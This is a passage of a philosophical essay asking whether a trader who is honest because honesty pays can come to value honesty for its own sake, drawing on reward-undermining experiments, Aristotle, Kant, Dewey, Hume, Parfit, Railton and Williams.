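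The main critics were Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger. Cameron and Pierce had published their own meta-analysis in 1994 and found no general harm from rewards. Part of the disagreement was about which experiments to combine. Deci and his colleagues thought that a reward could undermine only an existing interest, and accused the critics of hiding the effect by including dull tasks. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two kinds of task in 2001 and found that rewards increased people's willingness to do dull tasks. For interesting tasks, they too found harm when people expected a material reward only loosely tied to how well they did.

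The critics also thought that a few minutes of free time were a poor measure of lasting motivation. Someone who has just done a task for money may be tired of it, or disappointed that the money has stopped, but still return to it the next day. This objection is reasonable for many of the experiments, but not for the one with certificates, where the children had a week or more to recover.

### How could a reinforcement account explain this?

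Perhaps receiving toys reduces the internal reward, the pleasure of helping. If that pleasure falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the child's estimate will eventually fall to 0.2 as well, and she will help less than a child who never received toys. But the simple model treats the internal reward as fixed, so it cannot explain why toys would reduce it when praise does not.

Another possibility is that the toy changes what the child learns about the situation. She may come to see handing over objects as an exchange, in which she has no obligation to an adult who offers nothing. The effect of a reward would then depend on what she thinks it is for, as with the trader's sorting of flawed cloth and misled customers.

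In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared the effects of praising children's actions and praising their character. Children around eight years old won marbles in a game and gave some to poor children. The experimenter told some of them that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they were nice and helpful people. When the children later had chances to be generous in other ways, those whose character she had praised gave more. Both groups had received praise for the same act, so a model based only on the act and the size of the reward would not predict the difference. But praising character had no such advantage with younger children or with children of about ten.

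Telling a child that she is a helpful person may also lead her to value being that kind of person more than she values the help itself.

### Ryan and Deci's forms of internalisation

Ryan and Deci explain the undermining effect with self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that they act by choice, are competent, and are close to others. A reward that people experience as controlling weakens their sense of choice, while praise for doing well strengthens their sense of competence. The same payment can therefore increase or reduce motivation, depending on how a person understands it.

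The theory also describes how people internalise conduct that they don't enjoy. It distinguishes four forms of motivation:

| Form | Why the trader would be honest |
|---|---|
| External | Customers would leave if she lied |
| Introjected | She would feel ashamed if she lied, and proud if she did not |
| Identified | She thinks honest dealing is important |
| Integrated | Honest dealing also fits with the other things she cares about |

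People do not have to pass through these forms in order. Ryan and Deci argue that people are more likely to reach the last two if others explain the reason for a standard, acknowledge that it can be unpleasant to follow, and leave them some choice. In 1994, Deci and three colleagues tested this with a dull task, watching for dots on a computer screen. Participants who received more of this support spent more of their free time on the task. Those who continued also tended to say that they felt free and thought the task worthwhile. Among participants who received little support, those who continued longest tended to say the opposite, as if they were pressuring themselves.

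This improves on the simple reinforcement account because it explains why the same conduct can have such different motives. It also suggests which rewards could have helped the trader to value honesty. Her customers came back, thanked her and asked for her advice, which is closer to praise or an unexpected reward than to a promised payment for each flaw she disclosed. If she paid her assistant a bonus for every disclosure, he might stop disclosing flaws when the bonuses stopped, and be less honest than if she had never paid him.

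Peysakhovich and Rand mention a similar contrast among adults, from a study in which Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman added communication, punishment or repeated dealings to a trust game. People trusted one another more, but almost entirely because they expected better treatment. If anything, these incentives weakened the trust that came from people's own preferences. Rewarding honesty is therefore not always enough to make it an end in itself, and the explanation has to specify which kinds of reward have this effect and how people must understand them.

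### What would a test of final value need?

None of these experiments separates valuing cooperation as an end from other possible motives. Just before Peysakhovich and Rand's participants gave to strangers, they had made about fifty choices in a row, mostly to cooperate or mostly to defect. They may have continued from habit, or they may have cared about the recipient or about how they looked to the experimenter. The sums were also small. In the laboratory dictator game, the two groups differed by about 44 cents, and a person could give that much without caring deeply about anything. The experimenters also didn't remove people's desire for what cooperation had earned them, which is what the devaluation tests did with rats' desire for their reward.

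The experiments on undermining are limited in a different way, because the time a child spends drawing or helping in a free period can show how willing she is to do it, but not whether she values it for its own sake. Ryan and Deci call motivation intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable. They classify even fully integrated motivation as extrinsic, because the person acts for the sake of something beyond the activity. But the trader may dislike telling the tourist about the flaw and still value honest dealing for its own sake.

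A better experiment would last months. Researchers would assign some people to jobs where honesty brings in business and others to jobs where it does not. They would then move everyone to an unfamiliar job where honesty puts them at a disadvantage and nobody appears to be checking. They would also tell everyone how the first job may have shaped them. Someone who had merely carried over a profitable response could then correct it, while someone who had come to value honesty for its own sake could still decide to keep it.

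## How does this compare with Aristotle's account of habit and virtue?

The idea that people become honest by dealing honestly is more than 2,300 years old. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nature makes us able to acquire virtues, but that we acquire them only through practice. Nobody could train a stone to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times, but people can learn justice by practising it, as they learn building or the lyre. He also says that our dealings with other people make us just or unjust, which closely fits the example of the trader.

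Practice can also produce a bad character, just as playing the lyre makes bad players as well as good ones, which is why learners need teachers. Aristotle also noticed that a virtue makes the actions that produced it easier. People become strong by eating well and training hard, and strong people are best able to do both. Similarly, people become temperate by abstaining from pleasures, and are then best able to abstain.

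### How can anyone do just acts before she is just?

Aristotle raises a puzzle about his own claim that people become just by doing just acts. Doing just acts seems to require being just already. He replies that a person can write a grammatical sentence by chance, or because somebody told her what to write. She is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from her own knowledge of grammar. A child at a market stall can likewise give the right change because her mother told her to, without yet being just.

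Virtue also requires more than a craft does. A well-built house is good whatever the builder was thinking, but an honest sale may not be an exercise of honesty. Aristotle sets three conditions for acting as a just person does. The agent must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. Four traders who all point out the same flaw would fare differently:

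| | Knows what she is doing | Chooses honesty for its own sake | Acts from a firm character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates that honesty pays | Yes | No | No, her choice changes with the odds |
| Acts from habit | Perhaps not | No | Steady, but only where the usual cues appear |
| Resolves to be honest after a sermon, and lapses within a week | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the virtue of honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

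Habit in the psychological sense is not virtue in Aristotle's sense, because it involves no choice. It gives a person some of the steadiness Aristotle requires, but no reason for acting. When the trader turns the cloth over for a blind customer purely out of habit, she has not chosen to be honest with him.

In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani also concludes that a virtue cannot be just a pattern of behaviour, based on the case of continence. A continent trader returns an overpayment just as a fully virtuous one does, but their characters differ. Aristotle calls what they have a *hexis*, or settled state, and says it results from *ethos*, or habit.

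### How does practice teach someone to love fine action?

Repetition could explain why a person keeps acting honestly, but it is harder to see how it could give her a new reason for doing so. The best-known answer comes from the classicist Myles Burnyeat, whose *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980) starts from Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that certain acts are just or noble (the Greek word for "noble" also means fine or beautiful), and someone who has "the because" also understands why.

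According to Burnyeat, learners first take it on trust from parents or teachers that an act is fine. They then do such acts under guidance and find out for themselves that this is true. A child may at first believe an adult who tells her that sharing is just. Once she has learned to enjoy sharing because it is just, she knows this in a different way. On this reading, learning to enjoy just acts for what they are is the same process as learning that they are worth doing for themselves. Many scattered cases also give the learner a general attitude that no list of rules could fully express.

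The four-step explanation resembles this account. In both, a person acts well before she has the right motive, repeated experience changes what she cares about, and the change extends beyond the cases she practised on. Both also rely on something like reward, but a reward in reinforcement learning can strengthen an act whatever the person likes about it, while Burnyeat's learner has to enjoy the act because it is fine. If the trader enjoys disclosing a flaw because the customer then buys two lengths, she has not yet learned what Aristotle wants her to learn.

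The two accounts also differ in who selects the acts. Aristotle's learner has a teacher, who picks out acts because they are just. The trader's customers reward whatever pleases them, including both honesty about a flaw and flattery about how well a colour suits them. If she learned only from her takings, she would become attached to honesty and flattery alike. To come to value honesty in particular, she needs a way to tell the two apart, such as what her parents taught her or her own sense that the flattered customer has made a mistake.

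The philosopher Howard Curzer doubts Burnyeat's view that learners come to care about what is fine through the pleasure of acting well. Many virtuous acts are unpleasant even for virtuous people, as when a soldier faces wounds or a person admits a serious fault. They are even more unpleasant for learners, who don't yet have the right desires. And if a learner can enjoy an act for being fine only once she cares about what is fine, the enjoyment cannot be what made her care. Curzer thinks that, for Aristotle, moral progress comes mainly from pain. Learners first fear punishment, then feel ashamed of acting badly, and later regret it.

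The objection about enjoyment has less force if enjoying and caring develop together, as Burnyeat suggests, but then it remains unclear how either begins. A distinction in Curzer's *Aristotle and the Virtues* may help. According to a review of the book, he holds that virtuous acts can aim at acting nobly, at accomplishing something worthwhile, and at avoiding something harmful, and that success in each brings its own kind of pleasure. A trader who doesn't yet care about acting nobly could still be glad that a customer went home with cloth that would last. That pleasure is already about something other than her profit, and it might lead her to value honest dealing.

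### Must the learner already have a good motive?

The trader began to deal honestly because it brought in business. Interpreters disagree about whether Aristotle would expect such a person ever to become virtuous. Marta Jimenez argues in *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2021) that learners must act from the right motives at least some of the time before they have the virtue. She thinks shame makes this possible. But shame seems to concern reputation, and a person who fears disgrace need not love what is noble. Adam Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it offers one reply, because a person can be ashamed of what she did even if she knows nobody will find out.

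In *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, Hampson argues that learners need not start with virtuous motives. They can discover something in virtuous acts by performing them that they would not discover by watching others, and this can transform their motives. MacIntyre hopes that the child who plays chess for candy will make a similar discovery.

If Hampson is right, a trader who at first cared only about profit could come to value honesty by practising it, whereas Jimenez's view implies that she would only get better at profitable honesty. Few people care only about profit, though. If the trader already felt even a little ashamed of misleading people when she opened her stall, the four-step explanation could work on either reading. Profit would lead her to practise honesty, and some better motive would allow that practice to make her value it. The four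 steps would then explain how a weak concern for honesty grows strong, but not how that concern could arise from profit alone.

### How early does reason come in?

For Burnyeat, a good upbringing supplies "the that", and practical wisdom later supplies "the because", correcting and completing what the learner already sees. Other interpreters give reason a larger part from the start. Sherman (1989) argues that the traditional picture of habituation leaves out the role of practical reason in forming both virtues and the emotions that belong to them. If practice were mindless drill, it would be hard to explain how children became adults who could think for themselves. She compares the process to coaching. A parent who tells a child that her brother broke the toy by accident changes how she sees the event, and her anger may change with it.

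Vigani agrees that habituation involves thought. Aristotle says that learners need teachers, but if habituation were mechanical, they would need only someone to enforce the rules. Curzer objects that teaching has to come after habituation, because Aristotle compares good habits to soil prepared for seed, and farmers prepare the soil before they sow. Vigani replies that Aristotle expects habituation to continue into adulthood, so any teaching has to take place alongside it. Her own example is saying "please" and "thank you", which children start learning long before school. Even here, a child has to recognise a new kind of favour to give thanks for it.

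By contrast, Harley rejects the view that habituation engages the rational part of the soul. In *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, she defends what she calls a "neo-mechanical" account. Her reading would bring Aristotle closest to simple reinforcement learning. But it would leave even more to later teaching, since a learner whose reason took no part in her training would have to learn its purpose afterwards.

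Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that practical wisdom needs both good habits, which give people the right ends, and experience, which teaches them to recognise those ends in particular situations and find ways of achieving them. Her main evidence is Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers, who know a great deal about war but lack the right habits, with citizen soldiers, who have good habits but know less about war. Aristotle says the professionals run first when a battle turns against them.

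After twenty years at a market stall, the trader would know which customers are too shy to ask about a stain and which will not understand what "slightly irregular" means. A swindler has the same knowledge and uses it to cheat them. The trader can therefore learn much of what practical wisdom requires by working in the market, but that experience by itself does not guarantee that she will use her knowledge honestly.

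### Does usefulness play any part for Aristotle?

Aristotle lists three objects of choice (the noble, the advantageous and the pleasant) and says that a good person tends to judge all three correctly. So he does not expect her to ignore her own advantage. He also accepts rewards and penalties as part of education. He says that legislators try to make citizens good by forming their habits, and that punishment is a kind of cure that works through pain.

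Aristotle also thinks that virtue benefits the person who has it, because it is necessary for *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, flourishing in this tradition consists partly in acting virtuously, so nobody could describe a flourishing life without mentioning virtue and then recommend honesty as a way to get it. The trader, by contrast, could describe credit, customers and savings without mentioning honesty, so honesty can become a mere means to them.

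Aristotle seems doubtful that benefits of this kind often change what people care about. In his later discussion of friendship, he says that people who are friends for advantage part when the advantage ends, because they loved the profit and not each other. Lovers who came together for pleasure may stay together if familiarity has taught them to love each other's characters, but he does not say the same there of people who came together for profit. The four-step explanation conflicts with this view, since it predicts that a trader and a supplier who at first shared only business could also come to care about dealing well with each other.

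Its account of moral growth also doesn't require a person to decide to become better. Good (2024), in *Moral Transformation in Theory, Practice, and Application*, draws four stages from Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle. A woman at a work party where two glasses of champagne are enough may take a third without hesitation, take it after deciding not to, refuse it with an effort, or refuse it easily. In Good's account, she moves beyond the first stage by coming to see a temperate life as attractive and intending to live it. He deliberately leaves aside character that just happens to people, which is how the trader became honest, at least at first. She fits none of his stages because cheating wasn't profitable, so she never had to resist a temptation to cheat. She may have missed a struggle that would have shown her and others what she cared about.

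### Kant's shopkeeper and Dewey's wider notion of habit

Immanuel Kant describes someone very like her in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant says this is no reason to believe he acts from duty, because his own advantage requires him to be honest.

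Kant raises a separate objection to habit in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he denies that virtue is merely a long-practised habit of doing good acts. He argues that unless the habit results from firm, considered principles, it is like a mechanism and cannot prepare a person for every situation or protect her against new temptations. He also thinks that a person who acted from mere habit would lose the freedom with which she ought to adopt her principles.

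This is a fair objection to habit in the psychological sense and to cached values. A trader whose honesty is only a learned response to cloth and customers has nothing to keep her honest when she starts selling by post. The objection is much weaker against Aristotle, who requires choice as well as practice. *Practice and Enlightenment*, a thesis that compares the two philosophers on moral education, also concludes that the worry about mechanical training is unfounded in Aristotle's case. The objection applies more strongly to the four-step explanation, because none of its steps requires the trader to adopt honesty as a principle. To meet Kant's demand, she would have to reflect on her honesty and decide to keep it.

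The American philosopher John Dewey thought that such objections rely on too narrow an idea of habit. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he uses the word for any acquired and organised readiness to act in certain ways. A habit in this sense includes what a person notices, likes and dislikes, and it need not involve repeating the same movements. Dewey says that such habits make up the will. A man with bad posture, for example, cannot stand up straight just by deciding to, because even his sense of what standing straight feels like comes from his bad habits. For Dewey, the important contrast is between routine and intelligent habits, and reason is not opposed to either. The trader's honesty could then be a habit even when she guides the blind customer's hand to the flaw.

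Dewey also plays down the difference between means and ends. He regards them as the same series of acts, seen from close by as means and from far off as an end. He would therefore find it less surprising that people come to care about their means. But suppose two traders behave alike until honesty is no longer profitable, and then only one stays honest. Dewey's view does not remove this difference between them, and we still need some way to describe what the honest trader cares about.

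In *Habit Matters*, Hauerwas (2012) finds a similarly rich idea of habit in Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. He points out that baseball players repeatedly practice throwing and catching so that they can respond without thinking, and that these habits make complicated play possible.

### Virtue as a skill

Julia Annas makes a similar comparison in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). Vigani quotes her line that "virtue is not a matter of being habituated to routine". Someone who drives the same route to work every day may do it without thinking, and may take it by mistake on a Saturday. An expert pianist also plays without working out each movement, but she can change her playing as she goes because she has ideas about how the piece should sound.

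Annas thinks the difference comes from how people learn. A learner who only copies her teacher acquires a routine. To acquire a skill, she has to want to understand why the teacher does things that way, so that she can eventually direct herself and improve on what she was shown. Suppose the trader has two assistants. One has learned to turn the flawed side upwards. The other once asked the trader why she does it, and learned that customers can't judge what they can't see. When an order arrives by post, only the second will know to tell the customer about the flaw.

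This helps to explain how learning could make the trader honest in general, when simple reinforcement might not. She needs feedback on whether people understood her, as well as on whether they bought. If she is trying to describe her goods honestly, a customer who comes back annoyed because he misread "slightly irregular" teaches her something about how to do it.

But a person can have a skill without wanting to use it well. Aristotle remarks that a deliberate mistake counts less against a craftsman than an accidental one, while the reverse is true of virtues. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is no worse a pianist, but a trader who lies on purpose is less honest than one who misdescribes the cloth by accident. Hauerwas adds that a craftsman's product is separate from the work that made it, whereas the acts that make a person virtuous are part of the virtue. The comparison with skill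 therefore explains the intelligence in honest dealing but not the trader's attachment to it.

### Honest acts or an honest self?

A person who chooses honest acts for their own sake could be thinking mainly about the acts, about the people they affect, or about herself. Bernard Williams warned against the last of these in his essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976). A morally self-indulgent person does the same thing a generous person would, but he focuses on his own generosity instead of what somebody needs. The trader would be self-indulgent in this sense if her assistant were about to warn the tourist and she hurried over to do it herself so that she could be the honest one.

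When someone refuses to do something terrible to prevent something worse, critics sometimes say that she cares only about keeping her own hands clean. Williams thought this charge was often unfair. A trader who will not lie to her customers, even to drive a more dishonest competitor out of the market, may find it intolerable to deceive them. She need not be thinking about her own character, even though her refusal expresses it.

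Williams also observed, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), that people with a virtue rarely choose acts under its name. A brave man goes into the river because a child is drowning, and hardly ever because it would be brave. Justice is an exception, since a just person does choose acts because they are just. Honesty is probably closer to justice. The trader might naturally say "It would be dishonest not to", and she can mean this as a remark about what silence would do to the customer, without thinking of her own record.

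Thomas Hurka's theory gives a more exact account of what a virtuous person loves. It begins with a list of things good in themselves, such as pleasure and knowledge, and adds a rule, which *The co-evolution of virtue and desert* quotes: "If x is intrinsically good, loving x for itself is also intrinsically good." Loving something here means desiring it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it. Virtue is loving what is good and hating what is evil, each for itself.

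The rule also applies to its own results. If it is good that the tourist knows what he is buying, it is good that the trader wants him to know, and it is also good that she is pleased that she wants this. Hurka adds that loving a thing is always worth less than the thing itself. Suppose the tourist's knowledge is worth 10, the trader's concern for it 4, and her pleasure in that concern 1. She may take some pride in her honesty, but if she cares more about being honest than about whether he knows, her concern is out of proportion. This explains what is wrong with moral self-indulgence while still allowing people to value their own virtue.

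Hurka imagines two worlds to show that such attitudes matter apart from their results. In one, life is easy and pleasant, and people care only about themselves. In the other, resources are scarce and there is some disease, but people care about one another, though they have less pleasure overall. Many of us would choose to create the second world. Hurka also disagrees with Aristotle that virtue requires a firm character. He counts a single good attitude as virtuous even if it does not last, so by his standard the trader who was honest for a week after the sermon was virtuous during that time.

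*The co-evolution of virtue and desert* considers an argument that Hurka might use. There are so many different means to pleasure and other basic goods that it would be surprising if people first recognised virtue as one of them and then came to value it directly, so early in life and in such similar ways. The paper itself favours an evolutionary explanation of the similarity. The argument counts against using the four steps to explain why nearly everyone admires honesty. It is a weaker objection to using them to explain why one trader is far more attached to honesty than her neighbours, because people do differ in their experience of what benefits them.

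### Which of these could the four steps produce?

If shard theory is right that reward strengthens whatever thoughts are active at the time, what the trader comes to value depends on what she is paying attention to when she is rewarded. A customer's relief at hearing about a flaw in time could lead her to care whether customers know what they are buying, while neighbours who keep calling her the honest one could lead her to care about being that person. She earns the same money in both cases, so the money doesn't determine which value she forms. She would therefore be more likely to become morally self-indulgent if she learned honesty mainly through pride than if she learned it by paying attention to her customers.

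Selling cloth, repaying loans and dealing with suppliers also have little in common except that someone is relying on her. If she learns a single general end from all these cases, it is most likely that she should not mislead or let down people who rely on her. That end is partly about her acts and partly about other people. It is close to what Aristotle means by choosing honest acts for their own sake. It falls short of Hurka's love of what is good, because she could hate misleading people and still care little about how their lives go. To care about their lives, she would need sympathy, which the four steps don't supply.

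The steps could also give her much of the firm character Aristotle requires, if her other motives protect her honesty. They explain practical wisdom least well. Her customers never taught her when a truth is cruel, or how to weigh a promise to a friend against a debt. If nobody else taught her and she never thought about these questions, she would be like Burnyeat's well-brought-up pupil on his way to Aristotle's lectures, who knows that honest dealing is fine but has yet to learn why.

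## Is it rational to keep an end that began as a means?

Suppose the trader does start to ask why, and learns how she came to be honest. Customers rewarded honest dealing, her other motives protected it, and if customers had rewarded something else, she might now care about that instead. This history doesn't settle whether she really values honest dealing as an end, which is a question about her psychology. Whether she has reason to go on valuing it is a separate question. She could be sure she has the end and still conclude she would be better off without it, as a man may know he loves someone who treats him badly.

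The answer depends partly on what counts as a reason. She could judge her honesty by its effect on her income, by everything she now cares about, or by what is worth caring about regardless of her opinion. Philosophers who disagree about cases like hers are often applying different standards.

### Hume's sensible knave

In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume asks whether people who care about their own happiness do best by being virtuous. He thinks the answer is clearly yes for most virtues, since nobody wants to be bad company, for example, but that justice may be an exception. A "sensible knave" may agree that society needs honesty and that honesty is usually the best policy, but think that a well-chosen fraud would make him much richer without doing society much harm. So he follows the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions, such as the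 tourist.

Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. If a man is not reluctant to cheat, he has lost a considerable motive to be virtuous, and will probably act accordingly. But an honest person needs peace of mind and a clear conscience to be happy, and her dislike of cheating outweighs any profit.

Some of Hume's other remarks might persuade the knave himself. Knaves who mean to cheat only moderately and in secret often give in to a tempting opportunity and lose everyone's trust for good. That gives a knave a reason to be more careful, but not to be honest. Hume adds that even a knave whom nobody catches has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost almost nothing. But a successful knave can enjoy conversation and good health too, and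 he may spend his gains on something useful, such as medical care, instead of trinkets. He misses out only on being content with his own honesty, which he doesn't want.

This answer therefore persuades mainly people who already care about honesty. The trader is one of them, but even for her, peace of mind is a weaker reason than it seems. Suppose that lying to the tourist would gain her 5 but cause remorse as bad for her as losing 8. She does better to tell him the truth. But if a harmless drug could remove her capacity for remorse, she could lie and keep the gain of 5, so by the same reasoning she should take the drug. If she refuses because the tourist would still be cheated, she has a reason to be honest besides avoiding remorse.

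Hume also has an argument that does not assume the listener already cares. He imagines a man who could choose any disposition, and asks which desire would be the best foundation for his happiness. Satisfying any strong desire is pleasant. But kindness is also pleasant to feel and to remember, and other people wish a kind man well, whereas they envy a greedy or ambitious man's success. Even a selfish person could therefore have reason to want unselfish ends. However, this argument concerns generosity and friendship, so someone free to design his own character might still choose to be kind to his friends and cheat strangers.

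### Can anyone choose a final end for a reason?

Bertrand Russell held that reason concerns the choice of means, not ends. Schmidtz argues in *Choosing Ends* (2008, revised from a 1994 article) that people can choose even final ends by ordinary reasoning about means.

Schmidtz's main example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and comes to value surgery for its own sake. She chose surgery because she wanted a career, but that is no longer why she pursues it. Schmidtz calls her teenage aim a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieved it by giving birth to another end. Once she has settled on a career, that aim is achieved, but her commitment to surgery remains. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to continue.

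One objection is that Kate still wants something to live for, so her career and her marriage may be means to that end. Schmidtz replies by supposing that her husband dies. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, her devotion should end when he can no longer serve that purpose, and she should look for a replacement. She can't, because she had come to live for him in particular. He gave her so much to live for partly because she had stopped thinking of him as a means.

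The trader never chose to care about honesty the way Kate chose surgery. But Schmidtz thinks an end that someone didn't choose can still be rational in a sense, provided that acquiring it served ends she had at the time. He also thinks that people need no reason to have final ends they never chose, but do need a reason to reject them. If this applies to the trader's honesty, learning that it began as a way to make sales is not enough reason for her to give it up.

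A better reason for the trader to give up such an end would be that it leaves her with less to live for. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. He may be completely satisfied, but he could have had a fuller life. Honest dealing seems to do well by this standard. It demands skill, and people rely on the trader for it. Schmidtz thinks being relied on does perhaps more than anything else to convince people that what they do is worthwhile. But a smuggler could say the same about his loyalty to his gang. Someone could also accept that the trader was lucky to acquire her concern for honesty, and still think she makes a mistake each time it costs her money.

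### Parfit's objection to Gauthier

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. This contradicts Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, it is also rational to keep one's agreements when cheating would pay.

Parfit imagines two men on a desert island. The first has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the second to work for him. The second can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, as long as the first can see that he has changed. This change is rational, because threatening him would then be pointless. But suppose the first man threatens him anyway, and the bomb will kill them both if he ignores the threat. Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to ignore it, although it was rational to become someone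 who would. Similarly, the weaver would not have given the trader credit unless the trader was disposed to pay, but it doesn't follow that paying is rational once the trader has the cloth.

Gauthier changed his view in response to such problems. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed comparing the result of carrying out a plan with the result of never having adopted it. Suppose the trader earns 10 from the weaver's cloth and owes him 6. Paying leaves her with 4, and without credit she would have had nothing, so paying is rational. If the man on the island ignored the threat, he would die, which is worse than if he had never changed, so ignoring it is not rational.

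Under this test, she has less reason to be honest with the tourist. If she had never adopted her policy of honesty, she would have sold him the flawed length, so warning him leaves her worse off than she would have been, unless the policy still earns her more from other people than it costs her.

But these arguments use self-interest as the standard of rationality, and Parfit himself rejected that standard. He thought people could rationally act on things they cared about more than their own interests. If the trader values honest dealing as an end, she has a reason to warn the tourist, whereas the man on the island has no such reason to ignore the threat. Hume makes a related point about generosity. A miser who saves his income has in effect spent it on satisfying his avarice, and it is hard to see why someone who spends hers on a generous act has lost any more than he has. Parfit's objection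 is therefore a good one against the claim that each honest act is rational because an honest disposition is profitable, but it doesn't show that a person who already cares about honesty is irrational to act on it.

### Does a background test spoil the motive?

Perhaps she can value honesty for its own sake while remaining ready to give it up if it stops being useful. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game instead. He does, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis more for its own sake. He still wants to win, and he would have abandoned the new approach if it hadn't worked.

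Railton thinks people can pursue the general good in a similar way. A "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in whatever way does the most good, but doesn't calculate the results of everything she does. She usually acts from love, loyalty or honesty, and would change these motives if they stopped doing good. She accepts that even the best motives will sometimes lead her to act wrongly. If she trains herself to help immediately in emergencies, for example, she will occasionally cause harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. But she would do less good overall if she always stopped to think.

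Critics object that such people don't care about others in the right way. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker imagines a patient who is bored and lonely after a long illness. When the patient warmly thanks Smith for visiting, Smith insists that he is only doing what he thinks is his duty. The patient first takes this for modesty, but when he realises that Smith means it, the visit loses much of its value. Bernard Williams describes a man who can rescue only one of several people in danger, and rescues his wife. If his motivating thought was that she was his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he had "one thought too many". *The Alienation Objection* describes how critics use this phrase against utilitarianism, which they accuse of subordinating every other motive to a desire for the greater good.

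Railton accepts that this can happen. His character John says he looks after his wife, Anne, because people should help when they are especially well placed to do so, and he knows her needs best. Anne might reasonably feel hurt. Another husband, Juan, says he does things for Linda because he loves her. He adds that the world is better when people can have marriages like his only when a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping. Juan would live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible, but he needn't think about this when he makes Linda dinner.

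Railton also denies that a commitment has to be unconditional to be genuine. Even a genuine friendship may fade when one friend moves away. If caring about someone as an end meant putting that person before everything else, nobody could care in this way about both a husband and a child, because the two commitments might conflict.

Cocking and Oakley argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995) that keeping the test in the background does not solve the problem, because the conditions under which someone would end a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. If Juan would leave Linda as soon as he could do slightly more good elsewhere, she might feel alienated from him even if he never considered leaving.

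This is a serious objection to some background tests but not to all. Most people would end a friendship if they discovered that their friend was a murderer, and that doesn't make them false friends. Railton himself says it probably matters what a commitment depends on. If the trader would stop being honest as soon as it became unprofitable, her customers could fairly say she cares about their money. They would have much less reason to complain if she would stop only where honesty would do a customer serious harm.

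Another reply in *The Alienation Objection* is that concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian's motive. Wanting everyone to do well could just be wanting each person to do well, including this tourist. This reply would answer Stocker's patient fairly well, because Smith could have visited out of concern for him in particular. It works less well for someone who values honest acts as such, because utilitarians don't usually count an honest act as a benefit beyond what it does for people.

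### Truthfulness that works only as an end

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed a different relation between usefulness and final value. His method was pragmatic genealogy, which *Purity and Practical Reason* (Smyth 2023) describes as using fictional, quasi-historical models to find what might explain and justify our concepts and practices.

Williams imagines a small community whose members share a language but have no writing. They are in different places at different times, so each sees things the others need to know. They benefit from pooling their information, which requires them to form beliefs accurately and pass them on sincerely. But each person's accuracy and sincerity mainly benefit the others. If people were truthful only when it benefited them, many would use what others told them and contribute little of their own. To prevent this, people have to regard truthfulness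 as worth having for its own sake.

Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, calls such usefulness self-effacing, meaning that a practice is useful only because people do not engage in it for its usefulness. The usefulness of the trader's honesty may be self-effacing too, if customers trust her more because she doesn't consider whether each disclosure will be profitable.

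Williams gives two conditions that are together enough to make something an intrinsic good. People must need, or very nearly need, to treat it as one in order to meet basic human needs, and they must be able to do so coherently. Queloz explains that coherence requires people to make sense of the value from the inside by relating it to their emotions and to other things they value. The ancient Greeks understood truthfulness through honour and shame, while other societies have connected it with freedom, equality or self-respect. Recognising that it would be useful to value truthfulness for its own sake does not by itself make anyone do so.

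Colin McGinn objected that showing what truthfulness does for people can establish only that it has instrumental value. According to Queloz, Williams tries to show that people have good reason to value truthfulness intrinsically, as they already do, and does not claim that its usefulness gives it intrinsic value. Williams thinks that if people need to value it this way and can make sense of doing so, nothing more is required for it to be a real intrinsic good. Moore would have disagreed, because he thought an intrinsic good would be worth having even if it existed in complete isolation.

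McGinn also suspected that Williams's argument was a disguised form of utilitarianism, which Williams had criticised for being unstable. No one can consistently think that truthfulness is valuable in itself and also valuable only as a means. Queloz replies that Williams can drop the "only" because, unlike a utilitarian, he does not hold that well-being is the only thing valuable in itself. The trader can likewise go on valuing honesty both in itself and as a means after she learns that its usefulness helped to make it an end.

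This protects her from inconsistency, but it doesn't refute the knave. He can agree that everyone needs truthful people around them, and hope that others remain truthful. Williams's argument shows that a community has reason to teach its members to value truthfulness. It gives the trader less reason to remain truthful when that puts her at a disadvantage, except that she already values truthfulness and now knows it serves a purpose.

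### Does the origin discredit the end?

A genealogy can also count against a value. If the trader would have come to care about whatever her customers rewarded, her caring about honesty is poor evidence that honesty is worth caring about. Similarly, if someone discovers that her faith in a medicine comes entirely from an advertisement, the medicine may still work, but her faith in it gives her no reason to think so.

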